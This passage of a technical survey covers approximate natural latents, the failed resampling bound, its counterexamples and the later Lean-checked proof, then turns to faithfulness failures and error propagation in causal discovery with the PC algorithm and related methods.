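W is therefore a deterministic natural latent, and L is W plus noise unrelated to the observables. An exact natural latent requires a special distribution, in which, as Wentworth and Lorell put it, the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) states the equivalent condition in classical terms, showing that Gács and Körner's common information equals Wyner's exactly when the part that the two variables share explains all their dependence. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects these two measures to natural latents.

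### The step without an error bound

Now suppose the conditions hold only approximately, and somebody hands us a W that almost does its job. Write a₁ = H(W|X₁), a₂ = H(W|X₂) and d = I(L;X₁X₂|W). The rest of the proof then goes through with small factors:

| Step | Conclusion | Error at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W exists, with errors a₁, a₂ and d | no multiple of r₁ + r₂ |
| 2 | L determines W | e + a₁ + a₂ |
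| 3 | X₁ ⊥ X₂ \| W | d + e + a₁ |

The last bound holds because I(X₁;X₂|LW) ≤ I(WX₁;X₂|L) ≤ e + a₁. The first inequality comes from moving W out of the condition and grouping it with X₁.

The double Markov proof fails to transfer at the construction of W, which it defines as the conditional distribution of L given X₁. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let L be a noisy reading of X₁ that is right 51% of the time. The mediation error is zero, and the redundancy errors add up to 0.0003 bits. But L has slightly different distributions for X₁ = 0 and X₁ = 1, so W is a copy of X₁ and H(W|X₂) is a full bit, even though a constant would be a perfect deterministic latent here. Merging nearly equal distributions would repair this example, but it requires a threshold for "nearly equal", and any fixed threshold fails on long chains of distributions in which each differs only slightly from the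 next.

No other construction that uses only the redundancy conditions can do better. If they always gave a W with errors bounded by a fixed multiple of r₁ + r₂, the implication from Matúš's inequalities would have a finite factor, which the four-row distribution rules out. In that distribution, C corresponds to the latent, and B and D to the observables. The redundancy errors are tiny, but the mediation error is nearly 1 bit, so C is far from being a natural latent. Proving such a bound for natural latents therefore requires using mediation to choose W, not only in steps 2 and 3.

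The corresponding question for individual strings is open. Doubrovinski asks whether a suitable version of common information could replace mutual information in the approximate intersection property.

### The attempt to resample

In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a way around this step in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They redraw L from its conditional distribution given X₂ alone, so the new variable L′ satisfies L′ ⊥ X₁ | X₂ exactly. According to the paper, if the distribution is strictly positive and both redundancy errors of L are at most ε, then the error of L′ ⊥ X₂ | X₁ is at most 9ε.

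The proof of the deterministic theorem began with a search, starting from L′, for a latent where none of the three errors could be reduced without increasing another. Because one redundancy error was exactly zero, the conditions for such a minimum required any two latent values that could occur with the same X₂ to give the same distribution of X₁. Merging those values produced a latent that was a function of X₂. In the comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, its author calls the resampling step "load bearing" because latents with minimal errors do not have this structure in general.

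The argument for the factor of 9 had three parts:

1. Keep L with a small probability and otherwise replace it with a blank. This scales both redundancy errors, and the error after resampling, by the same factor. So it is enough to prove the bound for very small errors.
2. For small errors, approximate the Kullback–Leibler divergence by a second-order Taylor expansion, which turns it into a squared Euclidean distance between square roots of probabilities.
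3. Three steps, each no longer than the square root of ε on that scale, lead from one end of the comparison to the other. The total length is at most 3√ε, and its square is 9ε.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found in October 2025 that the expansion in the second part is invalid. The expansion requires the ratio of each outcome's two probabilities to be close to 1. Blanking out L makes both probabilities small but does not change their ratio. For example, if one distribution gives an outcome probability 100z and the other gives it z, the true divergence is about 2.2 times the second-order estimate, however small z is.

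Gillen and Harwood found the mistake because they already had a counterexample to the theorem, with a ratio above 10. Wentworth and Lorell then showed that the ratio has no limit. A distribution of the following form behaves this way, for a very small b:

| X₁ | X₂ | Probability with L = 0 | Probability with L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the rest, about ½ | b/10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000b | b |
| 1 | 0 | b/10 | b/10 |
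| 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

The observables X₁ and X₂ almost always agree. L is a fair coin when both are 1, and nearly always 0 when both are 0. L is also nearly always 0 in the rare case where X₁ is 0 and X₂ is 1. Redrawing L from X₂ alone makes L′ a fair coin in this case, so L′ is 1 half the time, which is extremely surprising given only that X₁ is 0.

| b | Larger redundancy error of L | Error of L′ ⊥ X₂ \| X₁ | Ratio |
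|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.8 |
| 10⁻¹² | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 14.8 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻²⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻²⁶ | 44.6 |

If we replace 1,000 with k, the error after resampling divided by the sum of the two original errors tends to 5(k + 1)/11 as b goes to zero. Since k can be as large as we like, no constant multiple of that sum always bounds the error after resampling.

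This example refutes the resampling theorem but not the deterministic conjecture. L has a mediation error of 0.69 bits, so it is not a natural latent. A copy of X₁ is a deterministic natural latent, with an error of 0.00002 bits for b = 10⁻⁹. Gillen and Harwood also had an example that includes the mediation error, in which the error after resampling was 9.77 times the largest of the three original errors, or 3.39 times their sum. Earlier numerical tests in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* had suggested a factor of about 1 for the sum.

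### What survives of resampling

Wentworth and Lorell checked the counterexample, accepted it and posted a series of updates. At one point they put the probability of a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory above 80%. They also proved a weaker statement that does hold under Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let Q be the distribution after redrawing L from X₁, S the one after redrawing it from X₂, and R the one after redrawing it from X₁ and then from X₂. Then

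D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S) = r₂ + r₁.

The proof splits D(P‖R) into D(P‖S) + D(S‖R). The same redrawing turns P into S and Q into R, and redrawing cannot increase a divergence, so D(S‖R) is at most D(P‖Q).

This bounds how far two rounds of resampling move the distribution away from P. The failed theorem needed the error of L′ under its own distribution, and these two quantities can differ greatly. In the example, the combination X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1 and L = 1 has probability about 500b after resampling from X₂ but only b under P, so it contributes little to an average taken under P.

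At the end of October, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, repaired the theorem by changing the measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them:

JS(U,V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M), where M = ½(U + V).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 bit, and its square root is a true distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality. When this divergence measures the three errors of L, let j₁ be the error of the redundancy condition that resampling makes exact, j₂ the error of the other redundancy condition, and j₃ the mediation error. After resampling, the second redundancy error is at most (2√j₁ + √j₂)² and the mediation error is at most (2√j₁ + √j₃)². Both bounds are at most five times the sum of the three original errors.

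The proof follows the same three-step path as the failed one, but every step is now valid. For redundancy, the steps from Q to P, P to S and S to R have lengths of at most √j₁, √j₂ and √j₁. If all the errors equal ε, the bound is 9ε, the same factor as before. In the counterexample with b = 10⁻⁹, the Jensen–Shannon error after resampling is only about 1.8 times the larger of the original errors, because an outcome that is very unlikely under one distribution can add only a limited amount to this measure.

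Lorell's theorem covers only resampling and doesn't produce a deterministic latent. It also measures error by Jensen–Shannon rather than Kullback–Leibler divergence. Jensen–Shannon divergence has no chain rule, so the square roots of the errors along a proof are added instead of the errors themselves, and m steps with an error of ε each give a bound of m²ε. The result can't be translated back to Kullback–Leibler divergence either. In the three rows of the table, the Kullback–Leibler error of L′ is 17, 26 and 80 times its Jensen–Shannon error, and this ratio grows without limit. Lorell left open which measure is right for latent variables.

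### Evidence before the proof

Three deterministic latents are available for any pair of observables. A constant has only a mediation error, I(X₁;X₂). A copy of X₁ has only the error H(X₁|X₂), and a copy of X₂ has only the error H(X₂|X₁). The best of the three has a small error when the observables are nearly independent or nearly identical, so the hard cases are those in between.

For instance, let X₁ and X₂ be fair bits that differ 11% of the time. A constant latent, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂ each have a total error of about 0.5 bits, and no other function of the two bits does better. X₁ and X₂ can also be generated as noisy copies of a hidden fair bit L, each wrong 5.8% of the time. L mediates exactly, and its redundancy errors add up to 0.36 bits. The best deterministic latent therefore has at least 1.4 times the error of the best stochastic one.

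Harwood and Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), optimized L numerically and found a largest ratio of about 1.82 for binary observables that are each 0 half the time. They almost had a proof for this case, but had shown only that their stochastic latent was a local minimum of the total error, not that it was the global one. Searches over unequal probabilities and over observables with three values each found no larger ratio. The ratios for three-valued observables clustered around 1.79.

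Attempts to extend the argument failed. One plan was to show that every stochastic latent's total error is at least a fixed fraction of the smallest of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). A comment under the post gives a counterexample in which each observable is a string of 2k fair bits, with the first k bits shared and the others independent. The shared half is an exact deterministic latent, with zero error, although all three quantities equal k. Any general proof must therefore consider functions that keep part of an observable and drop the rest.

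### The proof of August 2026

Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, settled the question with a computer-checked proof in the Lean language, after about a month of work with large language models. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function W of the pair such that, for every latent L,

I(X₁;X₂|W) + H(W|X₁) + H(W|X₂) ≤ C · (e + r₁ + r₂).

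The first version had C = 1,771, which contributors lowered to 698 and then to 96. Another Lean proof shows that C must be at least 1.948, so the ratio of 1.82 was not the worst case. With C = 96, the best factor known at the end of 2026, a total error of 0.001 bits becomes at most 0.096 bits. Someone else had formalized the same conjecture independently and without AI, and the proof also establishes that version.

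The bounded steps from the exact proof now apply to this W. The inequality in step 2 shows that L determines W to within 97 · (e + r₁ + r₂) bits. The mediator theorem, with W as the mediator and L as the redundant latent, gives the same bound on I(L;X₁X₂|W). So the double Markov property has a linear approximate version for natural latents if we count the mediation error among the premises.

The proof gives little insight into why this is true. Lorell did not try to write it out in prose and is looking for a shorter proof that constructs W explicitly. In small cases, one can try every function. There are 15 ways to group the four joint values of two binary observables, but 21,147 if each observable has three values.

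The bound applies to the sum of the errors. A natural stronger version, which would require W to mediate at least as well as L and bound W's redundancy errors by a constant multiple of L's, is false. Claude Opus 5, an AI model, gave a counterexample in the comments. Let X₁ and X₂ be fair bits that differ 10% of the time, and let L reveal X₁ with probability 1% and otherwise be blank. The redundancy errors of L total 0.0047 bits, and its mediation error is 0.526 bits. A constant W has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, which is slightly too high, and every other function of X₁ and X₂ has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times those of L. This ratio grows without limit as L reveals X₁ more rarely. The counterexample works because a random latent can mix revealing X₁ with revealing nothing in any proportion, which a deterministic function cannot do.

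Another Lean proof, written mainly with GPT 5.6, extends the theorem to more than two observables, with a factor that depends on how many there are. It covers both forms of redundancy and the cases between them.

### When two agents' predictions differ slightly

Another weak point of the theorems about translating latents, unrelated to resampling, is that they assume both agents assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), by johnswentworth and Lorell, shows that translation can fail when the agents' predictions differ even slightly.

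X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million bits each. In one possible world, X₁ is uniformly random and X₂ is an exact copy. In another, the two strings are independent and uniformly random. Alice gives the first world a probability of 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ and the second a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Bob reverses these probabilities.

- For Alice, X₁ itself is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and H(X₁|X₂) is less than a billionth of a bit.
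- For Bob, a constant is a natural latent, since under his distribution I(X₁;X₂) is also less than a billionth of a bit.
- The divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, because each needs a factor of 2⁵⁰ in evidence to switch to the other's view.

Their latents differ by a million bits, which is 20,000 times the divergence. This ratio grows without bound as the strings get longer and the probability of the other world gets correspondingly smaller.

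The divergence of 50 bits is small only relative to a million, but we can also make it small in absolute terms. Suppose both agents assign probability 0.0002 to the example's setup and otherwise expect blank strings. The divergence then falls to 0.01 bits, but Alice's latent still contains 200 bits that Bob's lacks.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem therefore tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy but not, in general, errors in the agreement on observables. A comment under the post version of their paper acknowledges this and adds that a version of the theorem based on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs all computer programs, does tolerate errors in that agreement.

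### Which published claims depend on the failed step

The post version of Wentworth and Lorell cited the August 2025 proof to justify considering only deterministic latents without loss of generality. The post's theorems never used resampling. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* had already derived the main properties of such latents in July 2024, a year before the faulty step appeared.

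| Claim | Uses the failed step? | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator nearly determines any latent that each observable nearly determines | no | proved, with error at most e + 2r |
| A deterministic natural latent is the smallest mediator, the largest redundant latent and unique up to relabelling | no | proved, up to the same kind of error |
| An agent with a natural latent can express it in terms of the other agent's mediator | no | proved if both agree exactly on the observables |
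| Resampling preserves redundancy under Kullback–Leibler divergence | it is the failed step | false for every factor |
| A stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one, with a factor of 9 | yes | proof invalid; a factor of 96 holds for the sum of the errors |
| Restricting the theory to deterministic latents loses no generality | yes | true for finite observables, up to that factor |

The stochastic version of the mediator theorem, from Wentworth and Lorell's March 2025 paper, doesn't use resampling either. It applies directly to a stochastic latent with small errors, which avoids the factor of 96.

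## Inferring a graph from independencies that hold only approximately

The natural-latent proofs start from given diagrams, whereas causal discovery infers a graph from data. A program tests many conditional independence statements, decides which ones hold, and looks for a graph that fits the results. The graph's arrows represent direct causes, so a wrong graph can lead to wrong predictions about the effect of an intervention.

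### Faithfulness and effects that cancel

d-separation justifies only half of this inference. Every d-separation in the true graph produces an independence, but an independence can also arise by accident. Programs therefore usually assume faithfulness, which means that the distribution has no independencies beyond those its graph implies.

Suppose exercise makes people eat more, which raises their weight, but exercise also lowers weight directly. With each variable scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, let

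food = 0.6 · exercise + noise,

weight = 0.5 · food − 0.29 · exercise + noise,

where the noise terms are Gaussian and independent. The indirect effect of exercise on weight is 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.30 and the direct effect is −0.29, so their correlation is only 0.01. For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ,

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²),

which gives 0.00007 bits here. With a direct effect of −0.30, the two effects would cancel exactly and the distribution would be unfaithful. With −0.29 it is faithful, but a standard test at the 5% level needs about 78,000 observations to detect the correlation four times out of five. In a sample of 1,000, two independent variables appear to share about 0.0007 bits on average, ten times as much as exercise and weight really do.

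The dependence is much easier to see among people who eat the same amount. Given food, the correlation between exercise and weight is −0.25, which corresponds to 0.045 bits. But a program that has already accepted exercise ⊥ weight may never use this fact.

### How one wrong answer spreads

The best-known program of this kind is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who introduced it in 1991. It works as follows:

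1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Test each joined pair for independence, first without a condition, then given one current neighbour, then given two, and so on. At the first accepted independence, delete the edge and record the condition.
3. Find every triple X – Y – Z in which X and Z are not joined. If the condition recorded for X and Z does not include Y, direct the edges as X → Y ← Z.
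4. Direct any remaining edge whose opposite direction would create a new collider or a loop.

Step 3 works because only a collider keeps its ends independent when the condition leaves out the middle.

With 1,000 observations, a correlation must exceed about 0.06 to be significant at the 5% level. PC will therefore usually accept exercise ⊥ weight, delete that edge and record an empty condition. Since food is not in the condition, step 3 produces exercise → food ← weight. One wrong test result has removed a real effect and reversed the arrow from food to weight. With correct results, PC would have kept all three edges and left them undirected, because a triangle implies no independencies that could be used to orient them.

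The mistake can also spread to edges that the program tested correctly. Suppose sicker patients get a higher dose of a drug and stay in hospital longer, while the drug shortens the stay. Age directly affects only how sick they are. With the same coefficients as before, dose = 0.6 · severity + noise and stay = 0.5 · severity − 0.29 · dose + noise, so the correlation between dose and stay is again 0.01. PC deletes the edge between them and produces dose → severity ← stay. Age is independent of dose given severity, so severity can't be a collider between them, and step 4 directs the edge between severity and age as severity → age, which would mean that illness affects people's age. The program has lost one edge and reversed the other three.

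A wrong deletion can even create a false edge. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a four-variable example. In the exercise model, suppose blood pressure depends on food and exercise in the same way as weight does, but weight and blood pressure don't affect each other. They are then independent given food and exercise. If PC has already deleted the edges from exercise to both, exercise is no longer a neighbour of either, so PC never tests this independence. Given food alone, weight and blood pressure have a correlation of 0.06. A sample of 10,000 is usually large enough to detect this but too small to detect a correlation of 0.01, so PC keeps a false edge between weight and blood pressure.

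### How common near-violations are

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence, because it has probability zero if the coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. This defence does not extend to near-cancellations, which have positive probability.

*Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012; first presented in 2003) defines a condition stronger than faithfulness for Gaussian variables. Strong faithfulness with threshold t requires every correlation and partial correlation to exceed t in absolute value unless d-separation makes it zero. A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to 0.0072 bits of mutual information, and a correlation of 0.01 to 0.00007 bits. Some graphs can't satisfy the condition when t is large. For instance, three independent causes of one variable can't all have a correlation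 above 0.58 with it, because the squares of these correlations add up to at most 1.

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, calculated how often strong faithfulness fails when one draws all arrow coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1 and gives every noise term a variance of 1. Each possible accidental independence corresponds to a polynomial equation in the coefficients. For the triangle in the exercise example, one such equation is

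(direct effect) + (first indirect step) · (second indirect step) = 0.

The solutions form a surface with no volume, but the region around it where the correlation is below t has positive volume. A triangle has six such surfaces. Larger graphs have many more surfaces, which are often more strongly curved, so the regions around them fill more of the space.

The first three rows of the table apply their lower bounds to graphs with 10 variables, and the last row gives their simulation results.

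| Graph | Violations at t = 0.1 | t = 0.01 | t = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with arrows pointing away from the root | at least 61% | at least 9% | at least 0.9% |
| Single loop, ignoring arrow directions | at least 99% | at least 37% | at least 4.5% |
| Two nodes linked by eight two-step routes | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | at least 64% |
| Random graph with two neighbours per node on average | nearly 100% | about 90% | about 70% |

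For a tree with p variables, the lower bound is 1 − (1 − t)^(p−1), with one factor of (1 − t) for each edge that might be too weak. In graphs with many routes between two nodes, the exponent grows exponentially in p.

Some violations come from weak arrows, which a researcher might not mind missing. To separate these from cancellations, Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations with all coefficients at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This greatly reduced the violations in trees, where nothing can cancel, but barely reduced them in graphs with many routes. PC needs only a restricted version of strong faithfulness, which covers fewer pairs and conditions, but the random graphs violated its main part almost as often.

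These percentages depend on the assumed distribution of coefficients. Uhler and colleagues point out that more coefficients near zero would increase the violations and more near −1 or 1 would reduce them.

### Why no method is uniformly reliable

Enough data will resolve any particular near-cancellation, but no single sample size is enough for all of them. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, distinguish pointwise from uniform consistency. A method is pointwise consistent if, for each distribution, its probability of a wrong answer goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if one sample size keeps this probability low for all distributions where the effect is either absent or above a chosen minimum size.

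In one of their examples, smoking affects a disease with coefficient b, while an unobserved factor affects smoking with coefficient 0.9 and the disease with coefficient −0.8. The correlation between smoking and disease is b − 0.72. If b = 0.7201, the distribution is faithful and the effect is large, but the correlation is only 0.0001. A million observations provide a total of only 0.0072 bits of evidence against independence. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that a method gives any particular answer differs by at most five percentage points from its value under exact independence. A method that correctly reports "no effect" 95% of the time when smoking is harmless and independent of the disease will therefore wrongly report it at least 90% of the time here. The same problem arises with a larger sample if b is closer to 0.72.

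Robins and colleagues prove that under faithfulness, pointwise consistent tests exist for this problem but uniformly consistent ones don't. The result covers every type of procedure, including Bayesian tests and scores, except those that never give a definite answer. A randomized experiment avoids the problem because it breaks the link between the hidden factor and smoking.

Zhang and Spirtes explain that the impossibility also applies without hidden variables if the order of the variables is unknown. If the order is known and nothing is hidden, cancellation between routes is no longer an obstacle, because one can test each possible arrow while holding the other earlier variables fixed. In the exercise example, this means testing the dependence between exercise and weight given food, which is 0.045 bits.

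### Weaker assumptions and other methods

Zhang and Spirtes prove that strong faithfulness restores uniform consistency for any fixed threshold t > 0. They also consider a milder condition, which requires every correlation between two variables, conditional or not, to be at least a fixed fraction of the direct effect between them. The exercise model violates this condition if the fraction is above 0.034 (0.01/0.29). The milder condition allows arbitrarily weak arrows, which can make the direction of a strong arrow hard to determine. In the graph X₁ → X₃ ← X₂ with X₃ → X₄, for example, one can determine the direction of X₃ → X₄ only if one can detect the other two arrows. Their modified method returns "no conclusion" when those two arrows look too weak.

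Another approach is to mark doubtful directions as ambiguous. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, describe the conservative PC algorithm. For each triple X – Y – Z, it tests many sets of variables that might make X and Z conditionally independent. If some of the sets that do so contain Y and others don't, the algorithm marks the triple as ambiguous. Its output is correct if the test results are perfect and no two variables joined by an arrow are independent conditional on any set of other variables.

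An even weaker assumption, triangle-faithfulness, applies only to sets of three variables that are all joined to one another. If Y is not a collider between X and Z, then X and Z must be dependent given every set that omits Y. If Y is a collider, they must be dependent given every set that contains Y. Triangle-faithfulness and the assumption that the true graph has no unnecessary arrows together make every remaining violation of faithfulness detectable in principle. An exact cancellation in the exercise example breaks triangle-faithfulness, and no amount of Gaussian data can reveal it, because exercise → food ← weight can generate the same distribution.

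Spirtes and Zhang use a quantitative version of triangle-faithfulness to construct uniformly consistent estimates of the effects identifiable from the data. Their method may miss an arrow with a small enough effect. They say it is unclear whether their weaker assumptions are substantially more likely to hold than strong faithfulness.

Score-based methods compare whole graphs instead of making separate yes-or-no decisions, but near-cancellations affect them too. By Cowell's identity, the collider exercise → food ← weight fits worse than the full triangle by only 0.00007 bits per observation. The Bayesian information criterion, a common score, penalizes the triangle's extra coefficient by ½ log₂ n bits, where n is the number of observations, so the wrong graph scores better on average until n reaches roughly 100,000. Uhler and colleagues mention a penalized-likelihood method that doesn't need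 strong faithfulness but requires a different condition on the size of the coefficients. How the two conditions compare is an open question.

Sparse graphs need fewer and simpler tests. Markus Kalisch and Peter Bühlmann proved in 2007 that PC can recover them even when the number of variables grows as a power of the sample size. Their theorem still requires a lower limit on all nonzero correlations, though the limit may shrink as the sample grows. For trees with a bounded number of neighbours and uniformly drawn coefficients, the bounds of Uhler and colleagues imply that this limit is realistic only if the number of variables grows more slowly than √(n/log n).

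Non-Gaussian noise provides information that correlations do not contain. *The Statistical Cost of Causal Discovery with Feedback* (Oh, Han and Park, 2026) studies linear models in which at most one noise term is Gaussian and variables may influence each other in loops. The method tests whether regression residuals are independent, not merely uncorrelated. This identifies the groups of variables that form loops and the arrows between groups, without assuming that correlations are faithful. In a graph without loops, each group is a single variable, so the method recovers the whole graph. With finite data, the relevant dependencies must still be large enough to detect.

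### What the d-separation bound can refute

The wrong graph exercise → food ← weight has only one premise, exercise ⊥ weight, so its diagram error is 0.00007 bits. It describes the observed distribution almost perfectly, but it wrongly implies that an intervention making people eat more would leave their weight unchanged. The d-separation bound limits how badly a graph's independencies can fail, but it can't show that the arrows point the right way or that a missing arrow has no effect.

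A dependence that exceeds the bound can refute a proposed graph. In the earlier chain of four variables, the bound on I(X₁;X₄|X₂) is 0.03 bits. Suppose this bound was computed from one study's upper estimates of the premise errors, and new data from the same population show a clearly larger dependence, say 0.05 bits with a margin of error of 0.01. Then at least one premise must fail by more than its upper estimate, but the bound doesn't identify which one.

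This check needs separate evidence about the premises. If all the errors come from the observed frequencies in a single data set, they satisfy the bound automatically, because those frequencies are themselves a distribution.

A small dependence is much weaker evidence that an edge is absent, because an effect of −0.29 can produce a dependence of only 0.00007 bits. Near-copies of a variable can also hide an edge, since each copy makes the other look unnecessary, as when the intersection property fails.

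### Recovering a graph when some answers are wrong

Another way to study unreliable tests is to allow a fixed number of wrong answers. *Learning Bayesian and Markov Networks with an Unreliable Oracle* (Harviainen, Parviainen and Sharma, 2026) assumes that the distribution is faithful and that a program can ask about every pair of variables given every set of other variables. Any of the answers may be wrong, up to a total of k. The program can then always recover the correct graph if and only if every other graph differs from it in at least 2k + 1 answers, where Bayes nets that imply the same independencies count as one graph.

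Undirected graphs can tolerate many errors. Suppose at most κ routes that share no intermediate nodes connect any two variables, counting only routes with at least one intermediate node. A graph on n variables can then tolerate at least

2^(n−κ−3) − 1

wrong answers. The reason is that some set of at most κ variables separates any two unjoined variables, and adding more variables to this set keeps them separated. One missing edge therefore affects a large number of answers. For a chain of 10 variables, κ is 1 and the formula gives 63. That is still only about 0.5% of the 11,520 possible questions, and Harviainen and colleagues caution that the number of possible mistakes also grows with n.

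Some Bayes nets, even ones with few arrows, cannot be identified if a single answer may be wrong. One example is v₁ → v₃ ← v₂ followed by a chain v₃ → v₄ → … → vₙ. Adding the arrow v₁ → v₂ changes only the answer to whether v₁ and v₂ are unconditionally independent. If that answer may be wrong, the other answers cannot determine which graph is correct. With three variables, this is the choice between the collider and the triangle in the exercise example.

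Tolerating one wrong answer from an independence test requires a graph to differ from its nearest competitor in at least 3 answers. In a computation covering all Bayes nets with five variables, the average difference falls from 8 for the empty graph to 3.8 for graphs with four arrows, and every graph with eight or more arrows has a competitor that differs in a single answer. Even with only two candidate graphs and at most one wrong answer, in the worst case the program has to run every possible test.

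### Controlling false edges

Jahn and colleagues have the more modest goal of limiting the share of false discoveries among the edges found. They count false discoveries as the fewest edges one would have to delete from the inferred graph so that the true graph implies every dependence the remaining graph implies. This count includes some edges that point the wrong way, as well as false edges.

Their m-conservative PC algorithm first estimates an undirected graph that joins two variables if they are dependent given all the others. For each pair, it then tests conditions drawn from the variables within m steps of either one in this graph. Unlike PC, it doesn't stop using a variable because of an earlier deletion. It marks triples as ambiguous if the accepted independencies conflict. The expected share of false discoveries is at most

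(Δ + 1) · α + p

under these assumptions:

- The model is linear and Gaussian, with no hidden common causes.
- No variable has more than Δ neighbours in the true graph.
- The estimated undirected graph misses a true edge with probability at most p.
- The independence tests have valid p-values, and α is the chosen significance level.
- The model satisfies a weak form of faithfulness that depends on m.

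For example, Δ = 3, α = 0.01 and p = 0.01 give a bound of 5%. The guarantee doesn't require a large sample.

The faithfulness condition concerns cancellation between a direct effect X → Y and the dependence created by conditioning on common effects of X and Y. Such a cancellation would remove the edge between X and Y from the undirected graph. The condition limits how many connected arrows can be affected by cancellation, so that variables joined by an arrow remain within m steps of each other. Even for m = 1 it is weaker than triangle-faithfulness, and for large enough m it excludes nothing. However, increasing m can require much more computation, because the number of possible tests can grow doubly exponentially in m.

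In simulations with 10 variables, violations were already rare for m = 2, but Jahn and colleagues recommend m = 1 as the practical default. On three constructed examples with accidental independencies, their algorithm had almost no false discoveries, while PC, conservative PC and a score-based method made errors. The algorithm left many triples ambiguous on data from a laboratory light tunnel with 11 variables and a known causal graph.

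An ambiguous output stands for several graphs, and the guarantee applies to the one with the fewest false discoveries. The guarantee doesn't limit the number of missed edges, and it doesn't count every wrong arrow as a false discovery. The true graph in the exercise example is a triangle, which implies no independencies, so exercise → food ← weight contains no false discovery by this definition. The hospital graph also contains none, even though all three of its arrows point the wrong way.
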